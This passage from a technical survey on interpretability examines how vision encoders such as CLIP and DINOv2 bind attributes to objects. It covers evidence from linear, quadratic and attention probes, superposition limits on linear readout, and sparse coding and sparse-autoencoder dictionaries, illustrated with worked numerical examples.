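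This doesn't contradict the high accuracy of probes, because decoding an embedding is a different task from predicting one. Suppose an encoder gave each of CLEVR's 24 coloured shapes its own random vector and added up the vectors of the objects in the scene. A linear probe trained on scenes that together include all 24 could identify them very well, since 24 random vectors are nearly orthogonal in a space with hundreds of dimensions. But none of these vectors could be predicted from the other 23. Koishigarina and colleagues tested their probes only on new pairings of objects that appeared in the training data.

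CLIP probably lies between this extreme and a simple rule. Its object vectors share a lot of structure (red objects, for example, have similar vectors), but the difference between the vector for a red cube and the sum of the vectors for red and cube looks arbitrary. If so, the image and text encoders share no rule for computing this difference, which would explain why LABCLIP's matrix failed on colour-shape pairs missing from its training.

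Uselis and colleagues describe CLIP's way of combining values as highly complex, but acknowledge that this complexity is relative to the methods they used to predict it. Failing to find a rule doesn't prove that none exists. The synthetic scenes also provide few examples for learning a rule. CLEVR has only 24 objects, so even 90% coverage leaves about 22 for training.

### Encoders that learn a product

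The same researchers trained new encoders to see whether any model of this type can learn a rule. The models resembled CLIP, with one transformer for scenes and another for queries, but both took lists of symbols instead of pictures and sentences. A query could be a single value or a whole object. Again, the test scenes contained only objects missing from the training data.

With 400 possible objects, the encoders needed about half of them in training to recognise new ones reliably. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance at 30% coverage to nearly perfect at 40%. A larger grid helps because each value occurs in more combinations, which makes memorising combinations less practical than learning how the values combine. The results were similar when the scene encoder received pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders, even with noise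 and overlapping squares.

These encoders' training not only had broader coverage than CLIP's but also included swapped objects as wrong answers, so their loss, unlike CLIP's, directly rewarded binding. The experiment shows that separate encoders can learn to bind in a way that extends to new combinations, but CLIP might need a different loss as well as more varied data to do the same.

Uselis and colleagues then compared formulas for the new encoders' embeddings. The additive formula has one vector u for each value and adds them up. The most successful formula also has a product, which for a red cube followed by a blue sphere is

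u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere) + v₁(red) ⊙ v₁(cube) ⊙ v₂(blue) ⊙ v₂(sphere),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The subscripts mark an object's place in the list and are essential. Without them, the swapped scene would have exactly the same product, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

On new objects, the additive formula recovered the values but not the objects. Adding a separate product for each object helped, and a product over the whole scene worked best, particularly on large grids. Across about 500 models, those that were better at recognising new objects also tended to fit the whole-scene product better. That product depends on both objects together, so these encoders bind well partly because they do not represent a scene as an exact sum of its objects.

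On CLIP and DINOv2, the formula predicted which values a scene contains, but its accuracy on new objects was close to zero. CLIP's embeddings do contain an interaction, but no product rule of this kind describes it.

### Products that a linear probe can read

A more general way to store products dates from 1990, when Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations. To bind a colour vector r to a shape vector f, multiply every entry of r by every entry of f, which gives the matrix r fᵀ. A scene is the sum of these matrices:

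B = r_red f_cubeᵀ + r_blue f_sphereᵀ.

One can detect a red cube by computing the score r_redᵀ B f_cube. If the colour vectors are orthonormal and the shape vectors are too, the score is 1 for a red cube and 0 for a red sphere. The score is a weighted sum of the entries of B, so a linear probe can compute it even though B contains products. Each weight is the product of an entry of r_red and an entry of f_cube, so one could build a probe for a new combination from the vectors for its parts.

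Some evidence that a trained network stores combinations as products comes from a game-playing model with no images. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studied the GPT model trained on Othello, which must bind each of 64 squares to its contents (empty, the current player's piece or the opponent's). Ordinary linear probes need 192 directions for this. A probe that multiplies a vector for each square by a vector for each type of content was also 99% accurate, with 58% as many parameters. Changing the product for a square and putting the result back into the network changed its next moves almost exactly as the rules require.

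The directions of the ordinary probes could also be reconstructed from these products. This was expected in the version with 64 dimensions for squares, because that many dimensions can express any set of 192 probes, up to constants that don't affect the predictions. The evidence for shared structure is that a smaller version with 52 dimensions was equally accurate, though this is only a mild compression. Still, the example shows that a successful linear probe is compatible with an underlying product structure.

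### Measuring binding in bits

Accuracy on two-object scenes doesn't show how much of the binding in a crowded picture an embedding retains. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang and colleagues measure this with information theory. They describe a picture by two lists of yes-or-no entries. F records which values are present, and O records which objects are present. With eight colours and eight shapes, F has 16 entries and O has 64.

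Uncertainty is measured in bits. If there are N equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty H is log₂ N, so each bit halves the number of possibilities. The binding information in an embedding Z is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the objects:

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z).

This includes information about values, because the list of objects also determines which colours and shapes are present. To isolate the pairing, Huang and colleagues subtract the information about values:

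I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z).

Their pictures are much more crowded than the two-object scenes. For each picture, they chose six colours and six shapes, which make 36 combinations, and placed 18 of these without overlap. The uncertainty about the objects in a test picture is 39.9 bits, of which 7.0 come from which colours and shapes were chosen. The remaining 32.9 bits correspond to about eight billion ways to pick 18 of the 36 combinations so that every chosen colour and shape appears.

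Nobody can compute H(O | Z) directly, so they estimated it from the loss of a probe that predicts O from Z. A poor probe has a higher loss and so makes the embedding appear to contain less information. They therefore compared several types of probe on DINOv2, using either the summary token or all the spatial tokens:

| Probe | Tokens | Objects judged correctly | I(O; Z), in bits | Pairing information, in bits | Share of 32.9 bits |
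|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | summary | 82% | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| quadratic | summary | 90% | 17.9 | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| deep network | summary | 90% | 19.4 | 13.9 | 42.4% |
| attention | all spatial | 99% | 36.8 | 31.0 | 94.1% |

Always answering "absent" would be right 72% of the time. The quadratic probe recovers almost as much pairing information as the deep network, which has about 46 times as many parameters. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the pairing information in the summary token is quadratic, assuming the deep network recovers nearly all of it.

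The 0.8% for linear probes probably understates what they can do. It comes from subtracting the 5.4 bits of value information found by a quadratic probe from the 5.7 bits of object information found by a linear one. Subtracting the value information found by a linear probe instead leaves 3.1 bits, or about 9%. The linear probe's accuracy of 82% also suggests that it recovers some of the pairing. Perfect information about values, with none about pairing, would give 72%, the same as always answering "absent", because it leaves a coin toss for each of the 36 possible combinations.

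Part of that advantage may arise because a probe evaluating one object also receives the correct answers for all the objects earlier in the list. The mathematics requires this, since the answers depend on each other, but it means the probes use more than the embedding. Without these answers, the quadratic probe's loss rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits. The ranking of the probes is more reliable than any single percentage.

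### A probe that multiplies colour by shape

Where a linear probe weights single entries of the embedding x, a quadratic probe weights products of two entries:

score = xᵀWx + b.

An invented example shows what this adds. Let x have four entries, which record whether there is something red on the left, something red on the right, a cube on the left and a cube on the right. To look for a red cube, take the two entries for red and the two for cube, multiply the matching positions and add up the results:

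| Left object, right object | x | red | cube | red · cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cube, blue sphere | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| blue sphere, red cube | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| red sphere, blue cube | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| blue cube, red sphere | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

The product is 1 when red and cube are in the same place and 0 otherwise. No linear probe can compute this product from the scene vectors. The vectors for the two scenes with a red cube add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the vectors for the two scenes without one. A linear probe therefore gives both pairs the same total score, whatever its weights are, so it can't score both scenes with a red cube above a threshold and both scenes without one below it.

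In general, the two parts are projections, Ux for the colour and Vx for the shape, and the score is their inner product:

score = (Ux) · (Vx) + b, which means W = UᵀV.

Huang and colleagues tested a probe of this form, with one colour projection for all red objects and one shape projection for all squares. It had a sixth of the parameters of the unrestricted quadratic probe, but was correct on 88% of objects, compared with 90%, and its loss was only 2.4 bits higher. Much of the structure that the quadratic probe detects is therefore shared across combinations. The projections in the example represent places, but those in DINOv2 could represent something else, as long as they match when a colour and a shape belong to the same object.

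The example also shows why a product at the readout doesn't imply a product in the embedding. Here the embedding only records which colours and shapes are where, and the probe computes the product. If the encoder had already computed it and stored it in a separate entry, a linear probe would have been enough.

This may explain how a shared colour-shape probe can work on DINOv2 even though Uselis and colleagues found no rule for predicting its embeddings of new objects. They scored their predictions with linear probes, which would miss any binding that can be read only through multiplication. An encoder could keep two kinds of information about pairing, one that linear probes can read but that is arbitrary for each combination, and one that follows a rule but takes a quadratic probe to read. One could test this by applying quadratic probes to the predicted embeddings, or by training the shared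 projections without red squares and then checking whether they can detect one.

### Two objects and eighteen

Linear probes reached 0.96 on CLEVR in the experiments of Koishigarina and colleagues and recovered 0.8% of the pairing information in those of Huang and colleagues. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Probes that scored 0.96 | Probes that scored 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in the picture | 2 | 18 |
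| Possible objects | 24 | 64 |
| Embedding | CLIP's image embedding | DINOv2's summary token |
| Question | What colour is the cube? | Is there a red square? (and so on for all 64 objects) |
| Score | share of correct answers | share of the pairing information |

The scores are on different scales. When the two colours in a two-object scene are known and different, the only uncertainty left is which colour goes with which shape, which is one bit. A probe that gets this right 96% of the time leaves about 0.24 bits, so it recovers 76% of the information. This is still far from 0.8%, but the other picture has 32.9 bits to recover instead of one.

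Crowding probably accounts for most of the remaining difference. In a sum of 18 object vectors, the small part that identifies a red square is hard to separate from the vectors of the 17 other objects, many of which are also red or square. The CLEVR probes on CLIP also lost accuracy as scenes contained more objects. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of colours and shapes from one to seven each, and the number of objects with them, the share of pairing information they could recover from CLIP fell too.

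The choice of encoder seems to matter less. With seven colours and seven shapes, the tests recovered 47.7% of the pairing information from CLIP and 41.8% from DINOv2. On CLEVR, they recovered 68.1% and 61.0%. These tests combined the summary token with the average of the spatial tokens. A version of CLIP that accepts larger pictures did better on the coloured shapes, at 56.4%. Binding is harder when objects hide each other. Lowering the camera in CLEVR scenes so that objects overlapped more reduced the share for DINOv2 from 58.7% to 45.0%.

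On photographs from Visual Genome, the shares ranged from 40% to 47%, surprisingly close to the results for synthetic shapes. These numbers are rougher because the researchers had to estimate the initial uncertainty by assuming that objects occur in photographs independently of one another, which isn't true of roads and cars, for example.

### Which patches belong together

The spatial tokens retain nearly all the pairing information that the summary token loses. To read it, Huang and colleagues trained a probe with a query vector q for each object. The probe compares q with every spatial token s_i, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted average of the tokens:

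a_i = exp(q · s_i) / Σ_j exp(q · s_j), average = Σ a_i s_i.

A quadratic probe then classifies this average. When the object was in the picture, the largest weight nearly always fell on a patch that showed it. The objects didn't overlap, so finding the right patch, like cropping, nearly reduces the 18-object problem to a single-object one. The 94% is good evidence that the summary token is the bottleneck in these pictures, but weaker evidence that using spatial tokens solves binding in general, because a large object covers many patches, and one patch may show its colour while its shape is visible only across several.

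For such objects, the encoder has to represent which patches belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide whether two patches of a photograph show the same object. Their quadratic probe computes xᵀWy + b from the vectors x and y of the two patches. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time:

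| Encoder | Best accuracy | Depth of the best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 90.2% | .78 |
| Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2% | .39 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | .65 |
| MAE, trained to fill in missing patches | 76.3% | .13 |

A linear probe could hardly have succeeded at this task, so the worse results of linear probes are weak evidence that the information is quadratic, though Li and colleagues take them as a sign of it. A linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. If a cube and a sphere each cover two patches, the scores of the two matching pairs add up to the same total as those of two mixed pairs, so the probe can't rank both matching pairs above both mixed ones. A better comparison is a probe that assigns each patch to a class, such as "car", and then checks whether the classes agree. The quadratic probe beat this one too,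 so the patches contain more information than the type of object they show.

How strongly a model separates individual objects depends on the layer. Li and colleagues made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The middle layers of DINOv2 increasingly separated the individual cars, but the later layers grouped all the cars together. Programs that match phrases to regions with CLIP use patch vectors from the last layer, but CLIP's best layer for this task is about two thirds of the way through.

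Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this information. In one layer of DINOv2, they isolated the part of each patch vector that their probe uses and shuffled it between patches. The accuracy of outlines for individual objects, measured by IoU, fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they instead replaced this part with its true average over each object, accuracy rose to 37.0%. Shuffling could also damage other information in the same part of the vectors, and Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown that object binding causes better performance.

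The probe is less reliable when two patches of the same object are far apart. High accuracy on random pairs of patches hides this, because two patches from the same object are usually close together. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) found that, for DINOv3, the average probability the probe gave to "same object" for two patches of one large object fell from 0.74 when they were less than three patches apart to 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. The decline was similar for CLIP. The probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% in objects of 64 patches or more.

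Singal also found that the probes were 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, even when the patches were equally far apart. A red cube beside a blue cube should therefore be harder for this mechanism than a red cube beside a blue sphere. Most of the synthetic tests of binding swap colours between different shapes or animals, which is the easier case.

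## What does superposition do to linear detection?

In the pictures with 18 shapes, a probe had to pick out one object's contribution to the embedding from those of 17 others. A probe has the same difficulty with single concepts under superposition, where an embedding represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The matrix W in y = Wz then has more columns than rows, so infinitely many lists of concept strengths z fit the same embedding y.

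Whether CLIP needs superposition depends partly on how it stores combinations. MIT-States labels are built from a total of 360 adjectives and objects, and a 768-dimensional embedding has room for 360 perpendicular directions. If each of the 28,175 possible adjective-object pairs also had its own direction, the directions could not all be perpendicular.

Neurons that respond to several concepts are weak evidence of superposition, which requires the concepts' directions to overlap. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) hypothesises that if the same neuron responds to both "red" and "square", a vision-language model may confuse a red circle with a green square. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such neurons also appear when perpendicular directions are rotated. If red lies along (1, 0) and square along (0, 1), rotating both by 45° makes each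 number in the embedding depend on both concepts, but a linear probe can still read each concept exactly.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose an invented embedding has only two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and encodes three concepts: red along (1, 0), cube along (0, 1) and shiny along (−1, −1). The last two columns of the table give the scores of two linear probes for red, which both answer "red" when the score is above 0.5:

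| Picture | Embedding | Probe A: y₁ | Probe B: 2y₁ − y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull blue sphere | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| dull red sphere | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| dull blue cube | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| dull red cube | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| shiny blue sphere | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| shiny blue cube | (−1, 0) | −1 | −2 |
| shiny red sphere | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| shiny red cube | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The shiny red cube has the same embedding as the dull blue sphere, so no decoder can tell them apart. If shiny red cubes never occur, probe B classifies all the other pictures correctly.

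However, a probe trained without shiny red spheres would probably not be probe B. The boundary with the largest margin on the remaining pictures is y₁ = 0.5, which is probe A. Probe A gives the shiny red sphere a score of 0, because shininess cancels redness in y₁, and so classifies it as not red. This error doesn't show up in training because no training picture is both red and shiny.

If concepts vary in strength, even the best linear probe can fail. Suppose a probe must decide whether the strength of red, z_red, is above 0.5. The boundary z_red = 0.5 is flat in the space of concept strengths but bends in the embedding. For dull objects, the strength of red is y₁, so the boundary is the line y₁ = 0.5. For shiny objects that aren't cubes, the strength of red is y₁ − y₂, so the boundary is the line y₁ − y₂ = 0.5. The two lines meet at (0.5, 0) and continue in different directions, so no single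 straight line is right for both kinds of object.

A non-linear decoder can handle the bend. The three concept vectors add up to zero, so adding the same amount m to every strength leaves the embedding unchanged. All lists of strengths that fit the embedding therefore have the form

red = y₁ + m, cube = y₂ + m, shiny = m.

If strengths can't be negative and at least one concept is absent, m must be the smallest value that leaves no strength negative, which is the largest of 0, −y₁ and −y₂. For the shiny red sphere at (0, −1), m is 1, which correctly gives strengths of 1 for red, 0 for cube and 1 for shiny.

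Barin-Pacela and colleagues analyse an example of this kind and derive a formula for how often a linear classifier fails. Their classifier is perfect on the two pairs of concepts it was trained on. The formula gives 75% accuracy on the third pair when the three directions are 120° apart, the target concept's vector is twice as long as the others, and strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In every error, the classifier misses a strong example of the target.

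Detecting whether a concept is present can be much easier than estimating its strength. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two concepts that share one dimension, one represented as 1 and the other as −1. If each is independently present 1% of the time, the best linear estimate explains only half of the variation in a concept's strength (an R² of 0.5), while an estimate that replaces negative numbers with zero explains 99%. But a linear classifier with a threshold of 0.5 detects the first concept as well as the non-linear estimate does, since both fail only when the two concepts occur together. A probe can therefore have a low R² and still be almost perfectly accurate.

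### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

With thousands of concepts, nobody can work out the strengths by hand. Sparse coding finds them by a search. It needs the matrix W, which researchers call a dictionary, and looks for the strengths that minimise

½ ‖y − Wz‖² + λ Σ |z_i|.

The first term keeps the reconstruction Wz close to the embedding. The second favours lists with few and small strengths, and λ sets its weight. In the three-concept example, the strengths add up to y₁ + y₂ + 3m, so minimising the total selects the right m.

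Barin-Pacela and colleagues use an algorithm called FISTA, which starts with every strength at zero. At each step, it compares the reconstruction with the embedding, adjusts all the strengths to reduce the difference, and then shrinks them, setting the smallest to zero. A concept wrongly included at an early step can drop out later. The search typically takes 100 to 300 steps for each embedding.

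This can only work if W gives different sparse lists different embeddings. The restricted isometry property is a sufficient condition. It requires W to roughly preserve the length of every vector with few non-zero entries. If at most k concepts are present at once, two possible lists differ in at most 2k entries. If W roughly preserves the length of all such differences, it cannot map a non-zero difference to zero, so no two lists share an embedding.

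Wide angles between the directions aren't enough. Three directions in a plane can be at most 120° apart, but even then, three vectors of equal length add up to zero. The invented example also lacks the property for two concepts at a time, and works only because strengths can't be negative. If they could be, a dull red cube would have the same embedding as something with a shininess of −1. Random directions usually have the property if the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times k log(d_z/k), where d_z is the number of concepts.

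For a real model, W is unknown. Classical dictionary learning estimates it by alternately finding sparse strengths with the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to improve the reconstructions. A sparse autoencoder is a faster alternative. Its encoder computes an embedding's strengths in a single step, usually by multiplying the embedding by a matrix and setting negative or small results to zero. Its decoder multiplies the strengths by a learned dictionary to rebuild the embedding. Training adjusts both parts to make the reconstruction accurate with few non-zero strengths. Neither method needs labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each direction stands for. This is also true of dictionaries trained on image and text embeddings.

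### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the requirements for a million concepts with 100 present at once. They ignore constant factors:

| Readout | Dimensions required | For this example |
|---|---|---|
| sparse coding | k log(d_z/k) | about 920 |
| linear | (k² / log k) log(d_z/k) | about 20,000 |

A CLIP embedding with 768 dimensions is too small for either. SigLIP 2's embedding has 1,536, which is more than the 920 given by k log(d_z/k), but sparse coding needed roughly twice that formula's value in simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, which would be about 1,840 dimensions here.

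The linear bound comes from Garg and colleagues. It allows an error of ε: the readout of every concept must be within ε of the true strength, whichever k concepts are present and whatever their strengths between −1 and 1. The constant depends on ε, and the theorem applies only if

ε > √5 · k^(3/2) / √d_z.

For a million concepts with 100 present, the right-hand side is about 2.2. An error that large is no restriction, because a readout that always outputs 0 is never off by more than 1. The figure of 20,000 therefore extrapolates beyond what Garg and colleagues prove. With a million concepts and an error below 0.5, their theorem covers at most 36 concepts at a time. For 36 concepts, the two formulas give roughly 370 and 3,700 dimensions, which is still a tenfold gap.

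The square in the linear formula arises because interference adds up across concepts. By a bound that Shi and colleagues review, a million unit-length directions in 768 dimensions have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.036. An overlap of that size is negligible for a single pair, but if 100 other concepts are present and each overlaps the probe by 0.036 with the same sign, the interference is 3.6, compared with a signal of 1. To keep the worst-case interference from k concepts below ε, each overlap must be below about ε/k. Overlaps between random directions shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions, so this requires on the order of k²/ε² dimensions.

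Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement does much better, even if each probe vector differs from the vector of its concept. With d dimensions, the table of inner products between all the probes and all the concepts has at most d independent rows. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, so if d is too low, many of the other entries can't be small, and some probe has 2k of them larger than ε/k in size. At least k of these have the same sign, so an input with k of those concepts pushes the probe's error above ε.

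Linear probes can recover every concept's strength to within ε even when the concept vectors point in almost the same direction, as Garg and colleagues show by constructing such sets of concepts. Each probe vector only has to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the *other* concepts. But these constructions need long vectors. If the concept and probe vectors all have lengths close to one, the concept vectors must be nearly perpendicular to each other too.

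The worst case is also rare. If the overlaps have random signs, those of 100 concepts typically add up to 0.036 × √100 = 0.36 instead of 3.6. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that with random directions and any fixed set of k concepts, a linear readout succeeds with high probability given on the order of k log d_z dimensions. The number of dimensions grows with k as slowly as it does for sparse coding, but the constants are larger. For a million concepts with 100 present, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 15,000 dimensions.

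That result requires a million readouts to be right at once, but someone looking for red things needs only the readout for red. With typical interference of 0.36 and a threshold of 0.5, a probe for an absent concept gives a false positive about 8% of the time. That rate may be acceptable for a common concept such as red. But if each picture shows 100 of a million concepts, the average concept occurs in one picture in 10,000. A search through 10,000 pictures would then return about 830 false positives along with the one correct picture. If only ten concepts are present, as might happen in a crop around one object, the interference falls to 0.11 and false positives almost disappear.

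Adding a non-linear function after a linear readout doesn't necessarily help. Garg and colleagues extend their bound to concepts that are either present or absent, where the probe only has to put the two cases on opposite sides of a threshold. They state this result for k below the square root of the number of concepts, although the proof seems to need at least about 4k³ concepts, or four million when k is 100. The extension also covers a linear readout followed by any increasing function, which includes the one-step encoder of a simple sparse autoencoder. Vompa therefore added repeated correction steps to the encoder. With these steps, the autoencoder reconstructed 76% of the variation in activations from a middle layer of a small CLIP model, up from 70%.

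### Testing on withheld combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used synthetic data to test whether superposition makes linear probes fail on new combinations. They gave each concept a random direction and each active concept a strength between 0 and 1. The task was to decide whether one target concept's strength was above 0.5. The target occurred only with concepts from one half of the list in the training data, and only with concepts from the other half in the test data.

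Sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the new combinations for every number of concepts from 50 to 10,000, so the embeddings contained the information. When sparse coding had to learn the dictionary from the embeddings, it reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but only with few concepts (the paper gives the limit as 500 in one place and 1,000 in another). With more concepts, it was less accurate than the linear probe because it no longer found the right directions. With 10,000 concepts, the correlation between the recovered and true strengths was only about 0.3.

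Several features of this test favour sparse coding. The embeddings are exact sums, whereas in the experiments on CLIP and similar encoders, sums of value vectors explained only about half of the variation that probes use. The task also depends on the strength of concepts, which is harder for a linear readout to recover than their presence. Some experiments also used close to the minimum number of dimensions that sparse coding needs, 47 for 100 concepts with ten active. In that setting, given enough training data, sparse coding with a learned dictionary was 88% accurate and the linear probe 68%. With 100 dimensions, the 100 random directions would almost certainly be linearly independent, and a linear readout could recover every strength exactly.

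Sparse autoencoders were less accurate than the linear probe in this setting, and more training data didn't change that. To find out why, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the autoencoders' dictionaries but replaced the one-step encoders with a full sparse-coding search. For most types of autoencoder, the correlation between the recovered and true strengths stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while classical dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95. The main problem was therefore that the dictionaries' directions were wrong. An exception was a type of autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths, whose directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones with 100 concepts.

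With 5,000 concepts, neither autoencoders nor classical dictionary learning found the right directions. When ten concepts were present, a standard autoencoder activated about 120, and fewer than 1% of these were correct.

A larger encoder didn't solve the problem of new combinations either. In an example with three concepts in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer to the autoencoder's encoder. The autoencoder then recovered the familiar pairs almost perfectly, but encoded every example of the withheld pair as a familiar pair.

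All their tests on real data use language models, and none withholds a combination. The table shows average accuracy on eight text classification tasks:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| linear probe on the activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

The gain is 0.17 percentage points for both models. For Pythia-70M, this is about as large as the variation between repeated runs of the linear probe. Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so these results show that the method is practical but not that it generalises better. Researchers could test generalisation on CLIP, because the image grids of colours and shapes let them withhold combinations.

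### Can right angles and superposition coexist?

Superposition seems to conflict with the right angles that the theorem of Uselis and colleagues requires, because perpendicular directions can't outnumber dimensions. Many more directions fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic data for testing sparse autoencoders, notes that random directions in large spaces already are. But the minimum of one dimension per factor holds whatever the angles, so with more factors than dimensions, linear probes must get some combinations wrong.

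This does no harm if those combinations never occur. A million yes-or-no concepts have 2^1,000,000 combinations, but only about 2^1,468 are possible if every picture shows exactly 100 of the concepts. In the example with red, cube and shiny, two dimensions are too few for all eight combinations, but linear probes can classify the other seven if the shiny red cube never occurs. The probes are 2y₁ − y₂ for red, 2y₂ − y₁ for cube and −y₁ − y₂ for shiny, each with a threshold of 0.5.

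A model could therefore represent a few factors that combine freely, such as colour, shape and size, with nearly perpendicular directions, while the directions for rarer concepts overlap. The evidence from CLIP, SigLIP and DINO is compatible with this, but it comes from datasets with at most seven factors, so it reveals little about how these encoders arrange thousands of rarer concepts.

New combinations of concepts may be especially vulnerable to interference, because the pattern of overlaps depends on which concepts occur together in training. Elhage and colleagues found that, in small networks, concepts that tended not to occur together were more likely to share dimensions. Shi and colleagues explain that such concepts can even have opposite directions with little interference, because they are rarely present at the same time. Concepts that often occur together may instead have similar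 directions, so that each helps to detect the other. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found clusters of concepts with similar directions in small networks trained to encode which words occur in internet texts.

Either arrangement works well on familiar data but can cause errors on unusual combinations. If hardly any training pictures show shiny red things, a network loses little accuracy by giving red and shiny opposite directions, but the two concepts partly cancel when a picture shows both. If red things are nearly always shiny, similar directions help on most pictures but can cause errors on a dull red object. There is some evidence of this effect in language models, where *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) reports that interference between concept directions predicts which combinations a model will get wrong.

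## Can sparse dictionaries find composed concepts in vision-language models?

Using a probe requires choosing a concept in advance. A sparse dictionary instead breaks an embedding into a weighted sum of a few directions, or entries, from a large collection, and the user sees which entries are active. If a picture of a red cube activates an entry for "red cube", or one for "red" and one for "cube", the dictionary has picked up the composed concept without labelled pictures. Dictionaries for CLIP do this for some common combinations, but they can't be relied on to do it for any particular combination a user chooses.

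### A dictionary made of words

In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) used CLIP's own text vectors as dictionary entries, so they didn't have to learn or name any. Their vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M. They removed near-duplicates and any phrase whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average of its two words' vectors.

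Image and text embeddings are offset from each other, so sums of raw text vectors can't match image vectors well. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the mean image embedding from the picture's embedding and the mean vocabulary vector from each text vector, then rescales the results to length one. It then applies sparse coding, with these text vectors as a fixed dictionary and no negative strengths. Allowing negative strengths made the reconstruction slightly more accurate, but often added words for things that weren't in the picture.

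With 5 to 20 active entries per picture, the rebuilt embeddings classified pictures almost as well as the originals. On photographs of faces, for example, accuracy fell from 98% to 97% for gender and from 91% to 88% for glasses. But their cosine similarity to the originals was often no better than with a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to non-semantic information in CLIP's embeddings. Some of the mismatch could also come from interactions between attributes and objects, which sums of word vectors can't reproduce.

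They also tested whether embeddings are additive by placing two photographs in opposite corners of a blank picture. The best weighted sum of the two photographs' embeddings had a cosine of about 0.76 with the embedding of the combined picture. That is a fairly loose fit, especially since even unrelated CLIP image embeddings tend to have positive cosines.

### How a red cube would come out

In an invented example, let the centred vectors for "red" and "cube" be perpendicular, and let the picture's centred embedding be their sum, rescaled to length one. With the weight λ of the sparsity term at 0.2, close to the values that Bhalla and colleagues used, three dictionaries give these strengths:

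| Dictionary | "red" | "cube" | "red cube" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two words | 0.51 | 0.51 | no such entry |
| the two words and a phrase exactly along their sum | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| the two words and a phrase at a cosine of 0.85 to their sum | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

In the second row, the phrase replaces both words because it rebuilds the embedding more accurately with less total strength. But Bhalla and colleagues remove phrases like this from the vocabulary. They would keep the phrase in the third row if it were common enough. SpLiCE would therefore describe this picture as "red" and "cube", perhaps with "red cube" at low strength.

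A phrase can also appear alone if the picture's embedding shares the meaning that the phrase has beyond its individual words. If the embedding equalled the phrase vector in the third row, only the phrase would be active, with a strength of 0.80. Real decompositions mix words and phrases. For ImageNet's pictures of curly-coated retrievers, the prominent entries included "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", so SpLiCE detected one colour-object combination, "black dog", as a single entry.

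### Dictionaries learned from embeddings

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary entries from the embeddings, so it isn't limited to common words and phrases. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained autoencoders for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 on 600,000 embeddings of COCO pictures and captions. To test whether the entries depend on chance, they trained five dictionaries of 4,096 entries on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings from different random starting points. They then matched the entries between each pair of dictionaries as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was only 0.16 for all entries, but 0.92 for the 512 most active entries of each dictionary.

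Those 512 entries account for about 99% of total activation. They include "red" and "two women", which combines a number with a kind of person. Rare concepts such as yaks fall among the other entries, which change from one run to the next. An unusual composed concept is therefore likely to get an unstable entry or none. There are also far more combinations than entries. Even the 17,455 usable entries that *From What to How* (2025) extracted from CLIP's summary tokens are fewer than the 28,175 pairs that the adjectives and objects in MIT-States could form.

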